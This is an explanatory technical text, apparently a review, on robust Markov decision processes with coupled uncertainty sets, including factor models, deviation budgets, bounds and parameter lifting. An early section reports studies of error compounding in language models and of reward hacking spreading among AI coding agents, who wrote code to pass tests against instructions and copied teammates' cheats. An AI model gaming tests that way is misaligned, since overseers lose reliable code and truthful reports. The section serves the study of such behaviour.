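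Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

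Sinha and colleagues tested whether past mistakes contributed to later ones by rewriting the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as that share rose. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse after one with errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For other models, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect.

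This effect does not change the chance of a run with no errors, because it begins only after the first error. It matters when a run can survive a few errors, because one error makes the run more likely to have too many. Clearing the history helps with this effect but would not fix a hidden flaw in the agent.

Errors can also pass between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated,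 compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of that gap may exist because some problems lead to more cheating than others, so Vaid also directly varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for an older model, gpt-4.1. Suppose three gpt-4.1 agents work in turn, and each sees the accepted work of those before it. If their choices were independent, the chance that all three cheat would be 9% cubed, or about 1 in 1,400. With the measured rates for agents that have seen a cheat, the chance is about 7%.

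The agents' cheating also had a common cause, a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and no cheat visible to them, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence.

In a further experiment, an AI reviewer checked each submission before the next agent saw it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the next agent almost always saw the cheat marked as rejected in the record. Even so, 59 of those 172 agents cheated too. A safeguard can therefore catch nearly every violation and still fail to keep the agents' behaviour independent.

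Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. On the first problem, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, the cheating did not spread.

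The strength of the dependence also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied far more often than an OpenAI one. An agent's response to others' errors can't be predicted from its error rate when it works alone, so Vaid recommends showing agents other agents' graded work during evaluations.

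## Which alternatives keep step-by-step planning possible?

The robust Bellman equation works for arbitrary rewards only if the uncertainty set is essentially rectangular. Modelling links between states while still planning one state at a time therefore requires some other restriction. Factor models require rewards that do not depend on the next state, and deviation budgets require an agent that can see how often the environment has departed from its normal behaviour.

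### Factor models

Sometimes a few underlying causes drive every transition. Goyal and Grand-Clément give the example of medicine, where genetics, demographics and the physiology of a disease influence how patients move between all states of health. A factor model represents such causes by $r$ unknown distributions over next states, $w^1,\dots,w^r$, called factors. Every transition distribution is a known mixture of them,

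$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i(s'),\qquad w^i\in\mathcal{W}^i.$$

The planner knows the weights $u_{sa}(i)$, which are non-negative and add up to 1 for each state and action. The adversary chooses each factor $w^i$ from its own set $\mathcal{W}^i$, independently of the other factors. Researchers call the resulting set of kernels r-rectangular. The kernels in this set are usually coupled across states, because the same factor can appear at many states.

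Suppose a patient is either well or ill each month. A patient who responds to treatment that month will be well the next month with probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and one who does not respond, with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. These two unknown distributions are the factors. A well patient responds three quarters of the time and an ill patient one quarter of the time, so both factors affect both states, in different proportions.

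The number of factors determines how tightly the states are linked. With a single factor, every state and action leads to the same unknown distribution. At the other extreme, any sa-rectangular set is a factor model with one factor for each state-action pair. The model helps only if the factors are independent. Goyal and Grand-Clément show that if the choice of one factor could restrict another, every uncertainty set would count as a factor model, including those whose worst case is NP-hard to compute.

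Adding one new state for each factor makes the problem rectangular, as long as the reward depends only on the current state and action. An agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ collects $r(s,a)$ and moves to new state $i$ with the known probability $u_{sa}(i)$. From there it moves to $s'$ with probability $w^i(s')$, without making a decision. The adversary controls only the transitions out of the new states, and its choices there are independent, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular. Each original step now takes two steps, so the planner uses a discount factor of $\sqrt\gamma$. Grand-Clément credits this construction to a suggestion by Erick Delage in 2019.

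In terms of the original states, the recursion is

$$\beta_i=\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}^i}\sum_{s'}w(s')v(s'),\qquad v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,\beta_i\Big].$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the lowest expected value of the next state under factor $i$. Each round takes $r$ minimisations instead of one per state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clément prove that the recursion finds the best guarantee and that a stationary deterministic policy achieves it.

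### An experimental comparison

Goyal and Grand-Clément tested whether factor models give less pessimistic guarantees than s-rectangular sets. In their first problem, from Delage and Mannor, an agent decides when to repair a machine that wears out in eight stages. The reward per step is 20 while the machine runs, 0 in the last stage of wear, 18 during a normal repair and 10 during a long one. The discount factor is 0.8.

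In the second problem, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient who is in one of five states of health or has died. While the patient lives, the reward per step is 10 for a low dose, 8 for a medium dose and 6 for a high dose, because higher doses are more invasive. After death, the reward is 0. The discount factor is 0.95.

Goyal and Grand-Clément approximated each problem's estimated kernel, using 12 factors for the machine and 8 for the patient, plus a fixed factor for death. Each entry of a factor could change by at most $\tau$, and the absolute changes to one factor could add up to at most $\sqrt{S}\,\tau$, where $S$ is the number of states. In the s-rectangular set, which they built separately, each transition probability could also change by at most $\tau$, but the absolute changes at each state could add up to at most $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$ across its $A$ actions.

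The table gives worst-case returns. The "ordinary policy" is the best one for the estimated kernel, and returns are scaled so that its return on that kernel is 100. The "robust policy" has the best guarantee over the set in question.

| Problem and policy | Uncertainty set | $\tau=0.05$ | $\tau=0.07$ | $\tau=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, ordinary policy | Factor | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
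| Machine, ordinary policy | s-rectangular | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| Machine, robust policy | Factor | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
| Machine, robust policy | s-rectangular | 91.90 | 89.09 | 86.62 |
| Patient, ordinary policy | Factor | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| Patient, ordinary policy | s-rectangular | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |
| Patient, robust policy | Factor | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
| Patient, robust policy | s-rectangular | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |

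The ordinary policy always has a higher worst-case return over the factor set than over the s-rectangular set, and Goyal and Grand-Clément conclude that factor models are less conservative. But for the patient, the best guarantee is higher over the s-rectangular set. This can happen only because the s-rectangular set does not contain the factor set, as they note.

The different limits on total change probably explain most of these results. The ordinary policy takes a single action in each state, so in the s-rectangular set the adversary can apply the whole permitted change of $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$ to that action's distribution. In the factor set, the distribution for any one action can change by at most $\sqrt{S}\,\tau$. Because the machine has two actions, the s-rectangular limit is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, times as large. The ordinary policy loses 1.46 to 1.48 times as much under the s-rectangular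 set as under the factor set, so the links between states probably explain little of the difference.

An agent that randomises can make the s-rectangular adversary divide its allowance among several actions. The factor set has no such shared allowance, so randomising does not help there. This may be why the s-rectangular guarantee is higher for the patient, who has three possible treatments.

Goyal and Grand-Clément also compared the robust policies on 10,000 random kernels near the estimate. The policy built for the factor set had the higher average return in every test. For the patient with $\tau=0.09$, it averaged 91.26 against 87.26 when the random changes had a factor structure, and 73.77 against 64.94 when they did not. In the machine problem, however, this policy was identical to the ordinary one, so its advantage there came from making no adjustment for uncertainty. These averages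 show how much return robustness gives up on typical kernels, but they do not test the worst-case guarantees.

### When shared factors make no difference

Grand-Clément and colleagues later compared a factor set with its own rectangular extension. If the set $\mathcal{P}$ is compact and rewards do not depend on the next state, they prove that every stationary policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\widehat{\mathcal{P}}}R(\pi,P),$$

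where $\widehat{\mathcal{P}}$ is the sa-rectangular extension. Under these conditions the links between states do not raise the guarantee at all.

In the proof, the reward for the current step is already settled, so the adversary only tries to make the agent land in a state with a low value. That value does not depend on where the agent came from, so the worst version of each factor is the same at every state that uses it. In the two-factor example, being ill next month is worse for the patient whether they are well or ill now. The adversary therefore chooses 0.8 for patients who respond and 0.2 for those who do not, in both states. Choosing separately at each state would give the same answer, as it did for the hundred identical doors.

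The theorem is consistent with the experiments because neither s-rectangular set in the experiments was the extension of the factor set. If Goyal and Grand-Clément had used the extension, the worst-case returns would have been equal. The s-rectangular extension would have given the same values too, because it lies between the factor set and the sa-rectangular extension.

Grand-Clément and colleagues extend the result to sets in which the weights are also uncertain, if the adversary chooses them independently at each state. The result also covers sets that follow a factor model at some states and are s-rectangular at the rest. In both cases, the worst-case value equals the value over the s-rectangular extension. Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that this undermines the case for these sets, which researchers introduced to avoid the pessimism of rectangular ones.

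Factor models can still help a planner estimate probabilities. Every state that uses a factor supplies data about it, so the range for one state may be narrower than data from that state alone would allow. But a rectangular set built from these narrower ranges gives the same guarantee as the factor model.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The equivalence can fail if the reward depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. It fails in the earlier two-state example, a single-factor model in which the agent earned 1 whenever it stayed in the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is about 4.99 over the original set but 0 over the extension, where the worst case always moves the agent to the other state.

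A reward that depends only on the state the agent enters doesn't prevent step-by-step planning, since the planner can count the reward as part of that state's value.

The enlarged state space no longer helps either, because the reward for leaving a new state depends on which original state the agent came from, and the new state does not record this. Making several copies of each new state would add that information, but the same unknown factor would then govern all the copies, which would couple the set again.

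Grand-Clément shows that computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard for such rewards, even with only one factor. In his notes, he credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof. The proof uses the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Each point becomes a state, and the agent moves from any state to point $j$ with the same unknown probability $p_j$. The agent earns 0 if it moves along a link, and 1 if it stays put or moves between unlinked points.

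If the largest clique has $\omega$ points, the adversary can give each of them probability $1/\omega$. Once inside the clique, the agent stays put with probability $1/\omega$ and otherwise moves along a link, so its expected reward is $1/\omega$ per step. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the adversary cannot make this reward any lower. Computing the worst-case return would therefore also give the size of the largest clique.

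The rectangular extension is easy to evaluate but can be far too pessimistic here. If every point has at least one link, the extension lets the adversary send the agent along a link at every step, so the computed guarantee is 0.

Rewards that depend on the next state can also make memory useful. Another of Grand-Clément's examples with a single factor has two states, and the agent in effect bets on whether it will stay or move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees $-3.33$. An agent that uses its first observed transition to guess which state is more common, and bets accordingly from the third step on, guarantees $-2.66$.

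### Factored states

Factored robust MDPs, a related idea with a similar name, apply to states made up of several variables. In a factored MDP, each variable's next value depends on only a few of the current variables. The robust version places an uncertainty set around each of these smaller relationships instead of around whole next-state distributions. Its main advantage is that planning requires much less data.

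Suppose ten pumps stand in a ring, each working or broken, and the agent can only let them run. Together they have 1,024 possible states. If each pump's next condition depends only on its own current condition and that of the pump to its left, a planner must estimate four probabilities for each pump, or 40 in all. A planner who ignores this structure must estimate 1,024 distributions, each over 1,024 possible next states.

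After 102,400 steps spread evenly over the states, each state has about 100 observations. The standard 95% margin from an earlier section is then 3.8. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, so the data exclude no distribution. With the factored model, every step provides an observation of each of the ten pumps, so each of the 40 probabilities has about 25,600 observations. The same formula then gives a margin of about 0.013 around each estimated probability.

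The resulting set is coupled because each of the 40 probabilities applies in 256 of the 1,024 states. If a working pump is always better than a broken one, the highest failure probabilities are the worst case in every state, so the extension adds no pessimism. Otherwise, planning state by state can give a guarantee that is too low, as with any coupled set. Each additional pump doubles the number of states, so large problems need approximations even when data are plentiful.

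### Limiting how often things go wrong

In a factor model, the adversary can choose the worst version of every factor. A planner may believe, however, that bad conditions are possible anywhere but will not occur everywhere in one run. Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed such a model in 2012, according to Grand-Clément, called "lightning does not strike twice". It has a normal kernel $\hat P$ and a rectangular set of possible deviations. The adversary can deviate at any step, after seeing the agent's action, but at most $k$ times in a run.

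The limit links the steps, because a deviation now leaves fewer for later. To handle this link, the planner adds the number of deviations so far, $b$, to the state. For $b<k$, the recursion is

$$\begin{aligned}v(s,b)=\max_a\min\Big\{&\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',b)\right],\\&\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',b+1)\right]\Big\}.\end{aligned}$$

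The first line applies if the adversary leaves the environment alone, and the second applies if it uses a deviation. Once $b=k$, only the first line applies. The new problem has $k+1$ copies of each state, and the usual methods for sa-rectangular sets solve it. Rewards can depend on the next state in any way.

The machine from the earlier value iteration example, which the agent can run hard or gently, illustrates this. The rewards and the discount factor of $\tfrac12$ stay the same. The most favourable probabilities in that example are now the normal ones, and a deviation replaces them with the least favourable for one step. For repairs, a deviation lowers the success rate from 0.8 to 0.5.

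If no deviations remain, the agent runs the machine hard, which is worth 18 from a working machine and 8 from a broken one. Now suppose that one deviation remains. If the machine is broken, the adversary uses it at once, which leaves the agent with

$$\tfrac12(0.5\cdot18+0.5\cdot8)=6.5.$$

If the machine is working and the agent runs it hard, the adversary also deviates at once, and the agent gets 16. If the agent runs it gently, an immediate deviation would leave the agent with 17. The adversary does slightly better by waiting until the machine breaks, which leaves the agent with 16.95. The agent should therefore run the machine gently until the adversary has used its deviation, and hard from then on.

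| Deviations remaining | Value when working | Value when broken | Best way to run the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 8 | Hard |
| One | 16.95 | 6.5 | Gently |
| Two | 16.43 | 5.86 | Gently |
| No limit | 15.88 | 5.29 | Gently |

The agent can follow this policy only if it knows whether a deviation has happened, because otherwise it doesn't know when to switch. It may be unable to tell, since ordinary bad luck can also break the machine or make a repair fail. Without this knowledge, it can guarantee 16.58 from a working machine against one deviation by always running the machine gently, or 16 by always running it hard. A more complicated policy might do better, but 16.95 is now only an upper limit.

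A guarantee computed with a budget, unlike one computed over a rectangular extension, can be too high if the agent cannot see how much of the budget the adversary has spent. Grand-Clément stresses that letting the agent see this is a major departure from the usual model, in which the agent sees only states and its own actions. Sometimes the agent can infer a deviation because it reaches a state that it could not have reached under the normal kernel. In other cases it needs a separate signal, such as an alarm or a weather report.

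The planner also has to choose the limit $k$. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of a disturbance. About 98% of runs will have at most five disturbances, so five seems a reasonable limit. But the same average rate could come from a hidden fault that is present in 10% of runs and causes a disturbance at 20% of their steps. Almost every run with the fault would exceed the limit, so the guarantee would fail to cover about 10% of runs instead of 2%. A deviation budget therefore suits isolated disturbances better than a lasting fault.

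### Remembering what is still possible

In 2016, Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised deviation budgets to k-rectangular sets, for tasks that visit each state at most once. The adversary's choice in one state may limit its options in later states. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states, the adversary's choices elsewhere can leave at most $k$ different sets of options there. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because choices elsewhere never change the options. A budget of $K$ deviations has $k=K+1$, because the options depend only on how many deviations, from 0 to $K$, the adversary has used elsewhere.

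The planner labels the possible remaining sets and adds the current label $x$ to the state. Without discounting, the recursion is

$$v(s,x)=\max_a\inf_{P_s\in x_s}\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+v(s',x')\right],$$

where $x_s$ contains the local kernels still possible at $s$, and $x'$ is the label after the adversary has chosen $P_s$.

This recursion can solve the hundred alternating doors if the shared unknown $p$ can only be 0, 0.01 or 0.02. All three values are possible until the adversary's choice at the first door fixes $p$ for the rest of the run. The planner therefore needs four labels, one for "any of the three" and one for each value. The recursion gives the correct worst case of 36.4%, whereas the rectangular extension gives 13.3%. If $p$ could be any number between 0 and 0.02, the planner would need infinitely many labels.

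The agent makes no decisions in the doors example, so what it observes does not matter. In general, the model assumes that the agent sees the adversary's whole choice at each state it has visited, including the probabilities for actions it did not take. Under this assumption, an agent with an unknown kind of spare part would learn which kind it had after one step. A real agent would see only whether the machine broke, which can happen with either kind. The adversary also has an advantage, since it can wait to see where the run goes before committing. The computed value may therefore differ from the worst case in a fixed environment even when the list of possible kernels is correct.

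Combining sets that each have a finite $k$, for example by union or intersection, gives another set with a finite $k$. But $k$ can become very large, even for a union of s-rectangular sets, and the enlarged problem can have up to $k$ copies of every state. Grand-Clément adds that it is unclear how to extend the method to runs of unlimited length, where the agent must return to some states and the adversary's earlier choices there would constrain its later ones.

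## What can be computed when the uncertainty is fully coupled?

Without the robust Bellman equation, a planner can still bound a policy's worst-case value from above and below. Evaluating the policy under any one kernel in the uncertainty set gives an upper bound. If the policy earns 16.2 under that kernel, its worst-case value is at most 16.2. A guarantee requires a lower bound, which must hold for every kernel in the set, including those the planner has not tried.

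For the machine with two kinds of spare part, starting in working order, trying the first kind gives an upper limit of 16.2, and value iteration over the rectangular extension gives a lower limit of 15.88. A planner who knows only these two figures can promise 15.88.

### Searching for a bad kernel

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, use gradient steps to look for the worst kernel in a convex set for a fixed policy. Their deterministic method calculates how fast the return would fall as each transition probability changed, finds the kernel in the set with the largest predicted fall, and moves part of the way towards it. It repeats this until the largest predicted fall is at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$. At each step, the predicted fall is a linear function of the kernel, so finding its maximum is usually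 easy even if the set is coupled.

The predictions are accurate only for small changes, so the search can stop at a kernel that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set. Li and colleagues bound the resulting error for problems in which every state can be reached from every other. If the search stops at $Q$, then

$$R(\pi,Q)-\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\;\le\;\delta_d\,(2\epsilon+\delta_{\mathcal{P}}).$$

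Here $\delta_{\mathcal{P}}$ measures how far the set is from being rectangular. It is how much further the linear prediction would fall if the adversary could use the whole s-rectangular extension, so it is zero for an s-rectangular set. The factor $\delta_d$ is the largest ratio, at any state, between the numbers of visits under two kernels in the extension.

Suppose the machine's owner may have any mix of the two kinds of part. The search stops at the first kind, with a return of 16.2, because moving towards the second kind only helps the agent. In the extension, the adversary could also lower the chance of repair from 0.8 to 0.5, which is predicted to reduce the return by a further 0.27. The machine would then spend 1.18 times as long broken. Multiplying 0.27 by 1.18 gives an error of at most 0.32, so the guaranteed return is 15.88.

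This equals the figure for the rectangular extension. The error bound can never give a better one, because its proof begins by replacing the original set with the extension, so the bound also covers every kernel in the extension. A planner who only wants a guarantee could run value iteration instead.

Li and colleagues also propose a randomised search that adds noise to each step so it can escape such stopping points. They prove that its expected result can come within any chosen distance of the true worst case, but the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters.

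Both searches were tested on a 25-cell grid with a coupled set of 2,400 parameters. For small sets, the randomised search found higher worst-case costs, so the deterministic search had missed the worst case. On grids of four cells, the difference was as large as 80%. The randomised search was also faster, taking 5 to 7 minutes instead of 8 to 33. But it ran for only 100 steps, far too few for the theorem to apply, so its results are also only upper limits on how well the policy does in the worst case.

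### A lower limit that keeps the link

A better lower bound must use what the planner knows about how the states are linked. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proposed doing this by letting the estimated value of each state depend on the unknown parameters.

For the machine, let $t$ be the share of the second kind of part, from 0 to 1. Gentle running then breaks the machine with probability $0.2-0.1t$, and a repair succeeds with probability $0.8-0.3t$. Consider the proposed values

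$$v_t(\text{working})=16.2,\qquad v_t(\text{broken})=7.2-1.8t.$$

The planner checks that neither exceeds the immediate reward plus the discounted proposed value of the next state. For a working machine, the right-hand side is

$$9+\tfrac12\left[(0.8+0.1t)\,16.2+(0.2-0.1t)(7.2-1.8t)\right]=16.2+0.27t+0.09t^2,$$

which is never below 16.2. For a broken machine, it is $7.2-1.53t-0.27t^2$, which is never below $7.2-1.8t$ because $t^2\le t$.

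Values that pass this test for every $t$ cannot exceed the true values, because applying the Bellman equation to them repeatedly never lowers them and converges to the true values. The planner can therefore guarantee 16.2 from a working machine. This equals the upper limit, so it is the exact worst case. If the proposed values could not depend on $t$, the best guarantee from this test would again be 15.88.

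In larger problems, the planner restricts the values to linear functions of the parameters and uses convex optimisation to find good ones. Li and colleagues note that this approximation is accurate only for small uncertainty sets. Even so, it can lead to much better decisions. They cite a machine repair experiment in which, under the true kernel, policies designed for the s-rectangular extension cost up to 30% more than policies from the linear method, and those designed for the sa-rectangular extension cost up to 60% more.

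### Uncertainty sets shaped like a ball

For some uncertainty sets, the worst kernel has a simple form. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that limit the total deviation from an estimated kernel $\hat P$ across all states and actions. In the Euclidean case, the squared deviations must sum to at most $\beta^2$.

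They argue that the rectangular extension of such a ball is far too large because its volume exceeds the ball's by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. But volume is a poor measure of pessimism. The set for the hundred identical doors is a line, which has no volume, yet its rectangular extension gives the same guarantee as the line itself.

Kumar and colleagues show that the worst kernel in the ball has the form

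$$P(s,a,s')=\hat P(s,a,s')-b(s,a)\,k(s').$$

The adversary shifts probability in the same direction $k$ everywhere, from valuable states to less valuable ones, and $b$ describes how it divides the permitted deviation among states and actions. The resulting loss is the largest value of

$$\frac{\gamma\,\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle d,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\,\langle k,v_b\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Under the estimated kernel, $v$ gives the value of each state, $d$ the expected discounted visits, and $v_b$ the values if $b$ were the reward. The numerator multiplies the harm from one unit of deviation by the amount of deviation the agent expects to meet. The denominator corrects for the way these deviations change the agent's later visits.

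Binary search can find this loss. For a guess $\lambda$, the true loss is greater than $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\max_{b,k}\;\gamma\left[\langle k,v\rangle\langle d,b\rangle-\lambda\langle k,v_b\rangle\right]>\lambda.$$

Each answer halves the range that could contain the loss. Kumar and colleagues require the entries of $b$ to be non-negative, which makes the maximum hard to compute, so they approximate it. The approximation can miss the adversary's best choice and make the policy look safer than it is. In their tests, a general-purpose optimiser found slightly larger losses on average, though it sometimes got stuck at much smaller ones.

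In the Euclidean case, the planner can avoid this problem by dropping the restriction on $b$. The kernel above lies in the ball whatever the signs of $b$, so allowing negative entries gives the adversary no kernels outside the set. The maximum is $\beta$ times the largest singular value of a known matrix, which standard software computes accurately. The binary search therefore yields a real guarantee.

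The main limitation is that the ball must be small enough to exclude kernels with negative probabilities. With 20 states, at least one next state has a probability of 5% or less, so $\beta$ can be at most about 0.05 for all states and actions together. If any transition is impossible under the estimated kernel, no ball is small enough.

### When only the rewards are unknown

Coupling causes much less trouble if the planner knows the kernel and is unsure only about rewards. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, assume that the true reward function lies within a distance $\alpha$ of an estimate $\hat r$. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. With Euclidean distance, the worst-case return is

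$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a)\;-\;\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)^2}.$$

The adversary lowers each reward in proportion to how often the agent collects it. The formula is exact, so it gives a guarantee without any search.

It also reproduces the bound for the 100 estimated rewards in an earlier section. There the agent visited each state once, so the square root was 10 and, with a radius of $11.15\sigma$, the loss is about $112\sigma$. An agent that visited one state 100 times would lose $1{,}115\sigma$. The penalty therefore favours policies that spread their visits over many states, whose errors are unlikely to all be large at once.

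A rectangular set that lets every reward fall by $\alpha$ would lower the worst-case return by $\alpha$ times the total number of visits. That total is the same for every policy, so a robust planner would choose the same policy as one that ignored the uncertainty. Finding the best policy for the coupled set is also manageable, because the worst-case return is a concave function of the visit frequencies, so every local maximum is a global one.

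Visit frequencies can also describe what a planner knows about the kernel. In *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Tirinzoni, Petrik and colleagues (2018) use an uncertainty set containing the kernels under which a reference policy would produce roughly the same average features over whole runs as in the data it generated. Suppose the boat's owner knows only that 60% of past trips by river succeeded. The chances of clearing the shallows and the bridge must multiply to 0.6, although either could be as low as 0.6. Another trip by the same route has a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.6, compared with 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) if the planner treats the obstacles separately.

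Such data give little protection to a policy that behaves differently. If the boat took a new route that included only the bridge, the guarantee would still be 0.6. The data also don't constrain actions that the reference policy never tried. Planning with these sets is also difficult, because Tirinzoni and colleagues reduce it to finding one policy for a mixture of MDPs, which is intractable in general even with two kernels.

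### Splitting the range of a shared parameter

Engineers often know exactly how states are linked, because the same physical quantity appears in many transition probabilities. A parametric Markov chain or MDP represents such a quantity with a symbolic parameter. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) gives the example of a network whose chance of successful transmission depends on a counter in the receiver. The planner wants to know whether a requirement holds for every parameter value in some region.

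One approach passes the whole system of nonlinear equations to a solver. Parameter lifting is faster but approximate, and *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) describes its two steps. The first step gives each state its own copy of the parameter, which removes the dependence between states. The worst case then occurs at the ends of each parameter's range, so the second step lets an adversary pick one end at each state. This turns a Markov chain into an ordinary MDP, and an MDP into a game between the planner and the adversary. The method requires each parameter to range over a closed interval and each probability to be linear in any one parameter when the others are fixed (*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, 2019).

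These steps produce a rectangular extension. If its guarantee is too low, the planner splits the parameter region and repeats the calculation on each part. Within a small part, separate copies of the parameter cannot differ much.

The boat's river route needs only two states, one for each obstacle. Suppose the water can now be at any level $w$ between 0 and 1. The boat clears the shallows with probability $0.6+0.4w$ and the bridge with probability $1-0.4w$. The true worst-case probability of clearing both is 0.6, which occurs at either end of the range. Bounding each obstacle separately over the whole range gives only $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, because it combines the shallows at $w=0$ with the bridge at $w=1$.

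| Water level | Lowest chance at shallows | Lowest chance at bridge | Guarantee for this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

One split raises the guarantee from 0.36 to 0.48, because the true level lies in one of the two halves and the boat has at least a 48% chance in each. That is still below the canal's 0.5. Splitting each half again gives guarantees of 0.54, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.54 for the four quarters. The lowest is above 0.5, so the river is the better route. With $n$ equal parts, the guarantee is $0.6-0.24/n$.

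The guarantee must hold for a single policy across all parts. A planner who finds a different best policy for each part cannot use the lowest of their values as the guarantee, because the agent does not know which part contains the true parameter.

Cutting the range of each of ten parameters into four gives over a million parts, although the planner can stop splitting a part once that part meets the requirement. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* points out that discarding every link between states often requires an immense number of splits, so it develops finer abstractions. For the boat, a planner could treat both obstacles as one step with a success probability of $(0.6+0.4w)(1-0.4w)$. The lowest value of this expression is exactly 0.6, so no splitting is needed.

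*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends the method to systems with random delays, where the question is whether an event happens before a deadline. It divides time into small steps and, where states share a parameter, adds parameters to separate them. The error from lifting again shrinks as the extreme values in each part of the region move closer together, so the planner can reach any desired precision over the original region.

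### Learning from sampled environments

If a planner can sample whole environments, each sample preserves the links between decision points. For example, a simulator might draw one wind speed and use it in every transition. The sampled environments then contain only combinations that can occur.

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses such samples to bound the risk that a policy will fail its requirement in a new environment from the same source. In the simplest case, the planner fixes the policy before drawing the sample. If the policy's lowest return in 1,000 independent environments is 50, the planner can be 99% confident that it would earn less than 50 in at most 0.46% of environments. If the planner also used the sample to choose the policy, the bound must account for how many of the sampled environments determined the choice.

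The planner may not know even the sampled environments exactly and may have to learn each one from experience. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) addresses this case. Its method estimates a range for every transition probability in each sampled environment and calculates what a policy can guarantee there. It then combines the estimation error and the uncertainty about which environment will occur in a single statement about new environments. The ranges ignore links between states, but they cover only estimation error and narrow as data accumulate. The method keeps those links when it accounts for differences between environments.

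Such a certificate limits how often the policy fails, but the policy may still do arbitrarily badly in the environments the certificate doesn't cover. A fault that affects one environment in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 1,000. The certificate also depends on future environments coming from the same source as the sample.

### Finding a good policy

A planner can search for the best policy by finding the worst kernel for the current policy, changing the policy slightly to do better under that kernel, and repeating. This works if the problem has a property called subgradient dominance. Roughly, this means that whenever a policy falls short of the best guarantee, some small change improves its guarantee at a rate proportional to the shortfall, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor policy.

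Several papers claimed that this property holds for very general uncertainty sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* shows that it can fail with only two kernels. The counterexample has two rooms, one safe and one dangerous, and a penalty state that costs the agent 1. The agent can tell the rooms apart but does not know which is dangerous. It has two actions:

- "Wait" keeps the agent in the dangerous room if it is there, but takes it from the safe room to the dangerous one.
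- "Go" keeps the agent in the safe room if it is there, but takes it from the dangerous room to the penalty state, and from there to the safe room.

The run starts in each room with probability 0.45 and in the penalty state with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that always waits incurs a penalty only if it starts in the penalty state, so its expected penalty is 0.1. An agent that always goes also incurs one discounted penalty if it starts in the dangerous room, so its expected penalty is $0.1+0.9\times0.45=0.505$.

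Small changes do not lead from the second policy to the first. If the agent waits 1% of the time in one room, that room may be the safe one, and the worst-case cost rises to 0.577. Waiting 1% of the time in both rooms gives almost the same cost. A method that makes small improvements therefore stays near a policy whose cost is five times that of the best one.

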